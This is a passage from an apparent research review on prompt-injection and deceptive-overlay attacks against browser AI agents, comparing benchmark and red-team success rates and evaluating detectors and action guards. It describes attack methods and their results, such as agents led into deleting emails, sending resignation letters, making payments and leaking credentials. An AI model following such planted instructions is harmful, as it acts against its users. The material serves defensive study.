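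The new evidence mostly concerns agents that receive both a screenshot and the accessibility tree. Screenshot-only agents have fewer clues. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that one such agent, without added defences, made its first click inside the pop-up but away from the close button on 71.8% of 234 VPI-Bench pages. They note that such clicks can be common even when completed attacks are much rarer. Their result is compatible with REEF's, but it is a reason not to apply REEF's lowest rates to every product that uses a recent model.

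### The conflict with the evidence on dark patterns

The fall in engagement seems to conflict with *DECEPTICON*, in which Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible to dark patterns. But the two studies made different comparisons. *DECEPTICON* compared several sizes of one Qwen model, which comes close to isolating the effect of size, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Sol differ in size, training data, reasoning and safety training. Greater competence could make an agent easier to mislead while safety training makes it harder to mislead. The newer models' low rates would then mean only that safety training had the larger effect.

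Even in *DECEPTICON*, the pattern was less clear between generations than between sizes. In the same agent software, dark patterns steered GPT-4o 78.5% of the time and GPT-5 70.8% of the time, a modest improvement. The study included no models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it doesn't show whether the newest models would still fall for most dark patterns.

When Saban told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to follow any instructions or notices on the page, it still finished the user's tasks and ignored the attacks. This is some evidence that its resistance came from safety training rather than from the instructions it was given. The resistance was narrow, however. When Saban put hostile instructions into files that coding agents load as guides to a task, one method succeeded against the same model in all 40 attempts. A model trained to resist instructions in any outside text should have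 done better. It is more likely that developers have concentrated on attacks in web pages, which researchers have tested much more heavily.

The type of lure may matter as much as the training. A pop-up in REEF invites the agent to leave its task, and the agent can resist by ignoring it and carrying on. Carrying on does not avoid many dark patterns, such as an unrequested item in the cart, because they are part of the task itself. The results for two models fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 ignored pop-ups in the shopping tests but followed every redirected link, and GPT-5.6 Luna still fell for 30% of single dark patterns in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

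Saban's altered labels are an apparent exception, because they changed parts of the page that the agent needed but never succeeded. But most of those changes were meant to make the agent enter something the user had not asked for, and the agents typed the values from the user's request over whatever was already there. The redirected links did not require the agent to depart from the user's request, so an agent could follow the request carefully and still carry it out on the wrong site.

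None of this shows which explanation accounts for most of the difference. GPT-4o is the only model in both REEF and *DECEPTICON*, and it did badly in both. Testing GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on dark patterns, with the same agent software, would show whether their resistance extends beyond invitations to click. Separating the effect of safety training from that of size or reasoning would be harder, because it requires two versions of a model that differ only in whether they received that training. For the leading closed models, only the developers can make such a pair.

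## How resistant are current products in their makers' own tests?

In a browser test that Anthropic published in July 2026, attacks succeeded against its model Claude Opus 5 in 3.7% of attempts, and in none when Anthropic switched on its strongest safeguards. The model's predecessor, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 31.5% on the same test without safeguards. Anthropic has changed its browser test several times, which makes older and newer figures hard to compare, and it gives no separate rate for overlays or false labels.

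### How developers train resistance

Developers use reinforcement learning to make a model more resistant to attacks. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had placed attacks in simulated web content and rewarded the model for identifying the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them, even if they sounded urgent or official.

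According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026), when an attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library that it uses to train later models and the detectors that run alongside them. The attacks come from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use.

For Atlas, the browser it has since retired, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a second language model as an attacker. The attacker proposes a piece of hostile text, and a simulator works out how the agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the text after each simulation, repeating this several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over real attackers.

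Reinforcement learning suits this search because a serious attack may take many steps, and its success is often clear only at the end of the run. OpenAI reports that its attacker could lead the agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps. It also reports that the attacker used some strategies its human testers had not found. In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

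OpenAI then trained the agent against the best attacks the attacker had found, giving priority to those that still worked. By 22 December 2025, all Atlas users had a version trained this way. The company also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

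Anthropic, which uses both human researchers and automated systems to find attacks, wrote a month earlier that the humans are consistently better at finding creative ones. This is compatible with OpenAI's experience, since each method may find attacks that the other misses.

Both companies mainly describe their aim as teaching the model to ignore hostile instructions. OpenAI adds that the agent should stay aligned with what the user intended, which could cover more than hostile instructions. But neither aim clearly covers redirected links like the ones GPT-5.1 followed in the shopping tests by Shi and colleagues.

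### Anthropic's browser figures

Anthropic has published results from browser tests since it began piloting its Chrome extension in August 2025. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded. "Safeguards" means protections around the model, such as detectors. These protections differed between tests.

| Published | Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
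| August 2025 | Pilot version of the extension | 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Professional testers' attacks, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same test | 3.7% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | Revised test, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.1% | 0% |
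| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Same revised test | 2.6% | 0% |

The 2025 pilot tests used a mode in which the agent acted without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes one successful attack in which the agent deleted the user's emails after reading a fake request from the user's employer for a mailbox clean-up. New safeguards stopped that attack and roughly halved the overall attack success rate to 11.2%, which Willison still called "a catastrophic failure rate".

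In November, Anthropic switched to an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. In this test, better safeguards helped more than a better model did. The new safeguards cut the attack success rate against the older Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0%, while the rate against Opus 4.5 without any safeguards was 8.0%.

The July 2026 figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. The safeguards in this test were "auto mode", which combines detectors that screen incoming content with an action guard that can block what the agent is about to do. With auto mode on, Opus 4.8's rate of 0.08% is one success in 1,290 attempts.

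Differences between the tests account for much of the movement in Anthropic's figures, in which attack success falls sharply in 2025, quadruples by Opus 4.8, and then returns to a low level. When Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 on its newer and harder test, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Those safeguards stopped only about a twentieth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with more than four-fifths in the older test.

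By then, Anthropic had retired its original evaluation for the pilot, because three of its newer models had reached a 0% failure rate on it even without safeguards. A developer has good reason to replace a test that its models no longer fail, but after each replacement, new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

The rates also differ in what they count. An agent sometimes takes a route that avoids the hostile content, so the rates from November 2025 and August 2026 count only attacks that the model encountered. For the July test, Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always saw the attack. The method of judging success also changed, from a grading model in November to a program inside each test environment in July.

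Comparisons within one edition of the test are more reliable. In July, the rate without safeguards was 31.5% for Opus 4.8, 29.7% for Mythos 5, 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than Opus 5 despite being at least as capable overall, so resistance did not follow general ability. This supports the view that specific training makes much of the difference.

The ranking may also have been affected by which model the attacks were developed against. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which describes the September version of the test, testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to other models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.7 may work better on its close successor, Opus 4.8, than on a model with different training. Someone who developed attacks against Opus 5 directly might therefore achieve a success rate above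 3.7%.

### Success per attempt and success per scenario

The system cards also report in how many scenarios at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. The same models can look quite different on the two measures.

| Model, July 2026 test, no safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 (9%) |
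| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 (7%) |

By attempts, Opus 5 was four times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5, but by scenarios they were almost equal. Opus 5's failures were concentrated in a few places. If every attempt had had the same independent 3.7% chance of success, the share of scenarios with at least one success would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.037)^10 ≈ 31%

The calculation predicts about 40 scenarios, but the actual number was 11. In those 11, more than 40% of attempts succeeded on average. Sonnet 5's failures were more scattered. The same calculation predicts 11 or 12 scenarios for it, close to the actual 9.

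The more useful measure depends on the attacker. Someone who plants one attack on a busy page gets one attempt at each agent that visits, so the rate per attempt is a better guide to how many users they will harm. If an attacker can keep trying against the same agent, only one attempt has to work, so the scenario rate is closer to their chance of success.

Repeated attempts made attacks on an older model, Opus 4.6, much more likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed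 within 30 attempts. Since all 200 attempts failed in some scenarios, the chance of success must have varied greatly between them.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to mislead AI agents with planted instructions. It worked with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers to build a benchmark from the attacks. The version in the Opus 5 system card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen, so the benchmark provides only indirect evidence about browser agents.

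Against Opus 5, one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. If the 15 attempts against Opus 5 were independent, the expected rate would be:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%

The measured figure, 2.0%, was a third lower. Rounding explains some of the gap, because a published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. Those limits give 2.2% to 3.7% after 15 attempts, so even the lowest estimate is slightly above the measured figure.

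Correlation between attempts could explain the rest. A scenario that resists one attack is likely to resist the next, so further attempts add less than the formula assumes. Suppose that 27 of the 28 scenarios were completely safe and that attacks in the other succeeded 5.6% of the time. The average over all 28 would still be 0.2% per attempt. After 15 attempts, the risky scenario would have failed with a probability of about 58%, and the average would be:

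58% / 28 ≈ 2.1%

This is close to the measured result. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but the example shows that the same average can result from a small risk in every scenario or a serious weakness in one. For a user whose ordinary work resembles the weak scenario, the average would understate the risk.

The gap between the projected and measured rates is larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against it succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed about 38% of the time within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%, still ten times that of Opus 5. Projecting from a single-attempt rate in this way can therefore greatly overstate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

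By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark, and the edition Anthropic reported had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attack success rates against Opus 5 rose to 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for 15, although the model had not changed. The newer Fable 5.1 did better, at 0.1% and 1.0%. Most of its failures came when it operated a computer through the screen, the setting most like a browser. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in that setting, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with software tools.

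The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran these tests, so they are more independent than Anthropic's browser test. Anthropic still chose which results to publish, but it left out models attacked in the recent competitions because attacks tailored to those models would have made them look worse.

### What a rate of zero means

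After the Opus 5 results came out, The Decoder published an article headlined *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article is more careful than its headline and notes that the figure of zero applies only with auto mode on.

None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.23% (the 95% upper limit). But successes tend to cluster by scenario, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of about 2.3% of scenarios. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

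A stronger attacker can greatly increase the success rate. In 2026, Gray Swan built a stronger version of its automated attacker for coding agents by training it for longer on more varied attacks. Without detectors, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9%, and at least one attempt succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios. With detectors, it rose from 0.4% to 18.2%. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than reality because the attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. That is a good reason not to treat 90.9% as a forecast. But the browser tests in the July and September cards included no comparable attacker, so their zero success rate may partly reflect weaker attacks.

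The model a user selects may not be the one that reads the page. Fable 5.1 has classifiers meant to stop people from misusing it for hacking or biology, and they can pass a request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the September browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards. Opus 4.8 handled about 11% of the attempts and accounted for 20 of the successes, a rate of roughly 17%. The rate was below 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the attempt itself. The classifiers therefore made the product easier for a third party to attack, though auto mode stopped all of these attacks.

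Neither column of the browser results describes every user's situation. Anthropic ran the tests in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which always has detectors switched on, so nobody uses it without safeguards. Only some people use it in auto mode. The July and September browser results include no rate for detectors alone. They also don't show how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked, so readers can't tell how much the added safety reduces the product's usefulness.

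In September, Anthropic disclosed that in some earlier tests by Gray Swan, runs labelled as having no extended reasoning had used it. In the computer-use test, the corrected rate for Opus 5 without extended reasoning was 3.57%, up from the 0.39% published in July. With extended reasoning, it was 0.18%. In the July browser test, however, Opus 4.8 did worse with extended reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

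### What developers disclose

VentureBeat compared documents from the three main developers in early 2026. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates by setting, for up to 200 attempts, and with and without safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on prompt-injection benchmarks but did not break them down by setting or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its predecessors but did not publish absolute rates.

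This comparison predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so it does not show what OpenAI and Google disclose now. When a developer publishes no figure, customers have no number to check its description against and cannot see how quickly the protection weakens under repeated attack. A missing figure does not necessarily make the product less safe.

The browser rates in the table above predate two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and cannot be assumed to apply to them. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that its system card also has a section on prompt injection.

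### Do the tests cover overlays and false labels?

None of Anthropic's browser figures measures overlays or false labels separately. The closest is a small additional test from August 2025 of four types of browser-specific attack, including form fields hidden in the markup and misleading text in a page's address or tab title. New safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic gave only the combined result, so readers can't tell whether some types were much more effective than others before the safeguards were added.

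The later tests may well include misleading controls. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that its detectors look for deceptive interface elements as well as hidden text and altered images. In the July 2026 test, agents encountered attacks through screenshots or by reading the page's text. Anthropic combined the rates for the two, so the results don't show whether visible deception works better than text in the markup.

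The Opus 5 card's definition of prompt injection also suggests a focus on commands. It covers malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent processes, which leaves out the plain "Continue" button in the television search. If the 129 scenarios included few such buttons, an agent could score 0% on the test and still click most buttons of that kind.

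## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Hostile pages aimed at AI agents exist on the open web, and researchers have misled released products with pages of their own. But as of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a user losing money, data or an account because a web page misled their browser agent.

Hostile pages, product demonstrations and confirmed losses are different grades of evidence. A hostile page on the open web shows that somebody attempted an attack. A demonstration against a released product shows that an attack can work on software people use, although the researcher chose the conditions. A confirmed loss requires a real victim and a record connecting the loss to the agent, such as a payment or an activity log.

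| Evidence | Hidden text | Visible overlays, false labels and fake sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile pages on the open web | Thousands of pages, though few try to steal anything | Very common, but apparently built for people |
| Demonstrations against released products | Several since 2025 | A few, mostly fake sites rather than overlays |
| Confirmed losses to users | None public | None public |

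### Pages that ask agents for money

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in mid-2026, describes two campaigns on live websites. In the first, a site posed as software documentation. Its operators used hidden text to tell AI agents that fixing an error required buying a licence for about $3, by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the site to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing service, with ten repositories that led to similar sites.

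Zscaler did not find that any real user's agent had paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site asked for. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* confirms that none matched. An agent could still have paid by card, which the wallet's history would not show.

Four of 26 models paid in Zscaler's test: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler had built the agent, told it to operate independently, and given it a payment tool that had no spending limit and used no real money. The result shows that some models will pay under permissive conditions, but it is weak evidence about products that ask the user before a purchase.

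The site showed human visitors the same false licence fee. Zscaler attributes the four payments to the hidden text but reports no test without it, so the visible claim alone may have led some of the models to pay.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to treat the imitation as the official site. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. The models only classified pages, but the result supports the idea that an agent needs an independent way to check whose site it is on.

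Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already found pages that tried to make agents send money. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) also describes a page selling "military glasses" that showed people a fake discount and invented customer comments, and contained hidden text telling any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this hidden text had worked against a real ad-review system.

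### How common are these pages?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* gives the broadest count. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly as they stood in October 2025, for phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two smaller sources brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

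Few of these were attempts at theft. The largest group, about 8,500 injections, was meant to make a model produce nonsense. About 4,100 others were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets or other private data, and none of the study's categories covers payments.

The injections were also crude. Nearly all of them told the model to replace its task, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise a sample of the pages, the models followed the planted instruction in about 1.6% of 5,200 runs. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Summarising is a narrower test than browsing, so agents with tools might do better or worse.

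In April 2026, Google reported a similar search of public web pages. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and messages meant to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no absolute numbers, so the rise could represent very few pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered Google's search and another by the security company Forcepoint, described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, though Google's findings are better evidence of slow growth than of a web filling up.

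### Demonstrations with hidden text

The best-known early demonstration targeted Perplexity's Comet browser. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that a hidden instruction in a Reddit comment could make Comet give away enough information for an attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

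Perplexity released a first fix two days after Brave reported the problem, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked. Brave published its findings a week later, then discovered that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack and reported it again.

In October, Chaikin and Sahib published Brave's second report, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. They misled Comet with image text too faint for people to notice, and another browser, Fellou, with instructions plainly visible on the page. The report's timeline lists no fix for either problem, and Willison said it was unclear whether the companies had made one.

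According to *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026), the security company Zenity showed in August 2026 that instructions in an email could make a browser agent read private files or hand over accounts when the user asked it to sort the inbox. These instructions were also hidden, so this is evidence about prompt injection in released products but not about overlays.

### Attacks through browser extensions

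Some reports of "hijacked" browser agents involve a browser extension rather than a hostile web page. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described research showing that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. Two months earlier, the security company Manifold had found that another extension could make Claude in Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

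These are serious weaknesses, but to exploit them an attacker must first get an extension into the user's browser. How well an agent recognises false buttons on a web page does not show whether it has these weaknesses, so they should not count as evidence for or against attacks by web pages.

### Demonstrations with visible deception

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published a test of six agents that relied on content a person could also see. A web page presented as a puzzle game led all six to copy login details from a harmless test file and give them to the page. The game used no overlay, but it misrepresented where one of its steps led, which makes it closer to a false label than Brave's hidden comment is.

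| Product | Date of LayerX's report to the company | Outcome, according to LayerX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report without acting |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 January 2026 | Attempted a fix, which failed |

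LayerX is the only source for the outcomes. Mascellino (2026) repeated them in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* on 24 June, while the news site was still asking the companies for comment. LayerX had found the problem in most of these products about eight months before the news coverage, so the test is weak evidence about the versions people were using by June.

The closest public match to a misleading shop or login page is an August 2025 test described in *Scamlexity*, a report by the security company Guardio. Guardio made an imitation Walmart shop with an AI website builder and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet refused, in others it asked the user to complete the checkout, and in others it bought the watch with the user's saved address and card. Guardio doesn't say how often each happened.

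Guardio also sent Comet a fake bank email that linked to a real phishing page. Criminals had built the page to mislead people and had been running it for several days. Comet opened the link, treated the unaltered page as genuine and encouraged the user to log in.

Journalists who tested Comet got a less alarming result. It filled a shopping cart but would not complete the checkout with payment details, according to iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*. Comet also stopped before paying in some of Guardio's runs, so the two results are compatible and suggest that its behaviour varied from run to run. They don't give a failure rate.

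None of these demonstrations misled a released product with a pop-up covering a page or a mislabelled button on an otherwise legitimate site. The public evidence for those attacks still comes almost entirely from experiments such as VPI-Bench, REEF and *LoginTrap*.

### ClickFix: the same overlay, aimed at people

Criminals already use overlays heavily against people. In ClickFix, a scam that first appeared in October 2023, attackers typically show a pop-up over a web page that looks like a routine check, with instructions for the visitor to run a command that installs malware on their computer. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report 2025 ranked ClickFix as the most common way attackers first got into a system, based on notifications from its Defender Experts service between July 2024 and June 2025.

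Many of these pop-ups appear on legitimate websites. Criminals use stolen passwords to log in to a site's administration pages and add the pop-up, which helps them steal more passwords. An overlay usually requires control over the site, and criminals regularly get that control this way, so limiting an agent to well-known sites would not entirely protect it.

It does not show that agents fall for the scam. The usual version asks the visitor to leave the browser and use the operating system, which only an agent that controls the whole computer could do. To mislead agents confined to a browser, criminals would need to ask for something else, such as a download or a login, but they could deliver the pop-up in the same way.

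Guardio tried such an adaptation by building a fake human-verification page that led Comet to download a harmless file. But the agent acted on hidden text that accompanied the visible checkbox, so the demonstration does not show that the checkbox alone would have worked.

### Why there are no confirmed losses

Two entries in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, the international economic organisation, overstate the harm described in the original reports. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that Zscaler's two campaigns resulted in "financial losses", but Zscaler reported only test payments, which involved no real money. *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) describes the harm in LayerX's test as "direct and realized", although the agents had copied a test file. It also combines that test with University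 of Washington research on the security of agentic browsers. Both entries state that AI generated the summary and that they do not represent the OECD's official views. Anyone counting the monitor's entries would still record two incidents with victims, although the original reports describe none.

The lack of confirmed cases could mean that criminals have little reason to target agents yet. Google suggests that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that until recently AI systems were too unreliable to carry out a harmful action even when an attack succeeded. Scams against people, such as ClickFix, also remain profitable.

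But losses could easily go unrecorded. A bank investigating a fraudulent payment may have no sign that an agent made it, and the user may not know either. If an agent falls for an ordinary phishing page, as Comet did in Guardio's test, the case looks like any other phishing, and the criminal may not have had agents in mind.

Searches of the web are also poorly suited to finding misleading controls. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* looked for known phrases in text, and the researchers acknowledge that this misses attacks in images and pages that show hostile content only to AI agents. A false "Continue" button contains no suspicious phrase, so the study's finding that only 236 of its injections were visible on the page does not indicate how many false buttons there are.

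### Do the companies reporting these attacks have an interest in them?

Nearly all of the companies reporting these attacks have a commercial interest in the subject. Zscaler's report ends by naming the product feature that detects the attack, and Unit 42's lists four Palo Alto Networks products near the top. Guardio sells protection against scams. LayerX sells a service described in its *AI Browser Protection* and has announced its acquisition by Akamai, a larger internet company. Brave disclosed that it was developing its own browsing agent when it found the flaws in Comet.

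This interest gives more reason to doubt the companies' conclusions than their observations. Other people can visit a hostile page or examine a wallet's payments, and a false report about a competitor's product would be risky to publish. The companies can more easily exaggerate what their observations mean. Zscaler describes its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact", and Unit 42 writes that attackers are actively using hidden instructions as a weapon, though it acknowledges that it knows of no confirmed success for its most prominent example.

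The companies may distort the record more through what they choose to publish than through how they word it. A security company gains little from announcing that six browsers all resisted its attacks, so we cannot tell from the published demonstrations how often products fail. Details that weaken a company's own case, such as Zscaler's remark about the larger payments and Guardio's statement that Comet sometimes refused to buy, deserve more trust.

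Companies that make agents have an interest in making attacks look less serious, both in their own tests and in their accounts of real attacks. Google, which sells a browser agent, found mostly crude attempts on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which does not promote a product, reports much the same, so Google's interest is probably not the only reason for its finding. Both searches were for text, though, so their agreement does not apply to overlays.

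## Can detectors and warnings catch a misleading overlay?

Current defences catch most pop-ups containing openly harmful instructions, but they miss most that look like ordinary notices. The plain "Continue" button in the television search is therefore harder for them to catch than a pop-up with instructions to upload a private file.

Developers can defend an agent by putting warnings or worked examples in its instructions, running a detector on each page, or using an action guard to check each proposed action before the browser carries it out.

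### Warnings and worked examples

A warning is an instruction to be careful and gives the model no new information about the page. In the first pop-up experiment, a plain instruction to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect. Zhang, Yu and Yang also tried a more specific one, to ignore any instruction to click. It cut the click rate of a screenshot-only desktop agent from 93% to 52%, but the website agent's rate fell only from 62% to 60%. The researchers caution that such a rule may also make an agent ignore useful instructions. When they repeated a warning at every step, the desktop agent still clicked at least once in 32% of tasks, and a small change to the pop-up's wording raised this to 44%.

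Worked examples did much better in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025). Each example pairs a screenshot and a task with a sample answer that first lists anything risky or distracting on the screen, then gives an action based on what remains. Some examples show harmless pages so the agent doesn't learn to suspect everything.

With these examples, the success rate of pop-up attacks on a GPT-4o agent fell from 58.3% to 5.1%. A plain warning cut the rate by less than a tenth, partly because agents reasoned that the pop-ups were legitimate links. The agent completed 45.8% of ordinary tasks with the examples and 40.3% without them, so they did not make it less useful. The examples worked best when the agent considered the risks before planning its action.

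However, Yang, Ci and Shou had written three examples for each kind of attack in their test, so the agent had already seen examples that closely resembled the pop-ups it had to resist.

### Detectors that read the page

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that reads the user's task, the page's markup and a screenshot at every step, then classifies the page as malicious or benign. They trained two small models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, on about 177,000 examples. About half the examples were harmless, and many of those also contained pop-ups, banners or messages, so the models could not succeed by flagging every overlay. They later trained the models against text aimed at the detector and an automated attacker that kept revising its attacks.

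Both versions of the detector caught every attack in four outside collections, including the pop-ups from the 2024 experiment and VPI-Bench. The larger version raised false alarms on about 19 of 7,605 steps (0.25%) in ordinary web tasks, which made the agent fail 2 of 802 tasks. In the researchers' own adaptive test, an attacker with ten attempts got past the detector in 3% to 6% of cases.

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for agents that see web pages only as screenshots. The detector receives only the screenshot, without the user's task. One part measures how much the strength of edges varies across the image, because the researchers found that attacked pages tend to look unusually uniform. The other searches the image's text for phrases that prompt an action, such as requests for a password or invitations to follow a link. The whole check takes 1.8 seconds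 and needs no graphics processor.

It caught 66% of attacks overall and 70% of the 2024 pop-ups. The average false-alarm rate was 9%, but on full screenshots it was 14%. If an agent looked at ten such pages and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − (1 − 0.14)^10 ≈ 78%

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 detectors on attacks published by other researchers. In two of the attack collections, the best text detectors caught nearly all the planted interface text that gave explicit instructions. When the planted text contained no explicit instruction, they caught between 0% and 8% of it, and combining five detectors did not raise the maximum above 8%. Such text can still mislead an agent, as the invisible fields in *EIA* did.

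A detector trained to find commands doesn't cover false claims, which the narrow definition of prompt injection also leaves out. Checking a screenshot of the page instead of its text sometimes helps. Text detectors caught about 1% of the 2024 pop-ups, whereas GPT-4o caught 75% of them from screenshots. But those pop-ups were conspicuous, so this result is weak evidence that GPT-4o would catch overlays that match the site's design.

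### Guards that check the action

An action guard checks whether the agent's next action makes sense for the user's task, so it does not have to detect whether the page is hostile. This check should also help against attacks that contain no command.

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built a guard called DeAction. It approves an action only if the action meets three conditions:

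- It serves the user's request rather than an instruction from somewhere else.
- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
- It could reasonably contribute to the task, even if it is inefficient or turns out to fail.

DeAction makes this judgement in two stages. A quick check approves actions that are clearly part of the task, such as opening the email program to send an email. Other actions go to a slower analysis, which looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action means, predicts its outcome and compares that with the user's goal. The guard receives the screenshot, the task, the proposed action and a short summary of earlier steps. If it rejects an action, it explains why and lets the agent propose another.

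The researchers tested the DeAction guard on tasks where planted instructions told agents that control a whole computer to do something harmful. When the guard used GPT-5.1 Instant, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's agent, and from 32% to 2% for the open model OpenCUA-72B. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 tasks per agent, so OpenCUA-72B's 2% is probably one successful attack. The agents' success rates on ordinary tasks changed little, with differences ranging from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 5.

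DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agents corrected 78% of these after receiving its explanation. An average step took 28.1 seconds, including 7.2 seconds for DeAction's checks. Ning and colleagues found that detection was notably worse when a weaker model did the slower analysis, so these results depend on a capable guard model. Their attacks also contained explicit instructions, the kind of problem they found easiest for the guard to detect.

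### What a screenshot leaves out

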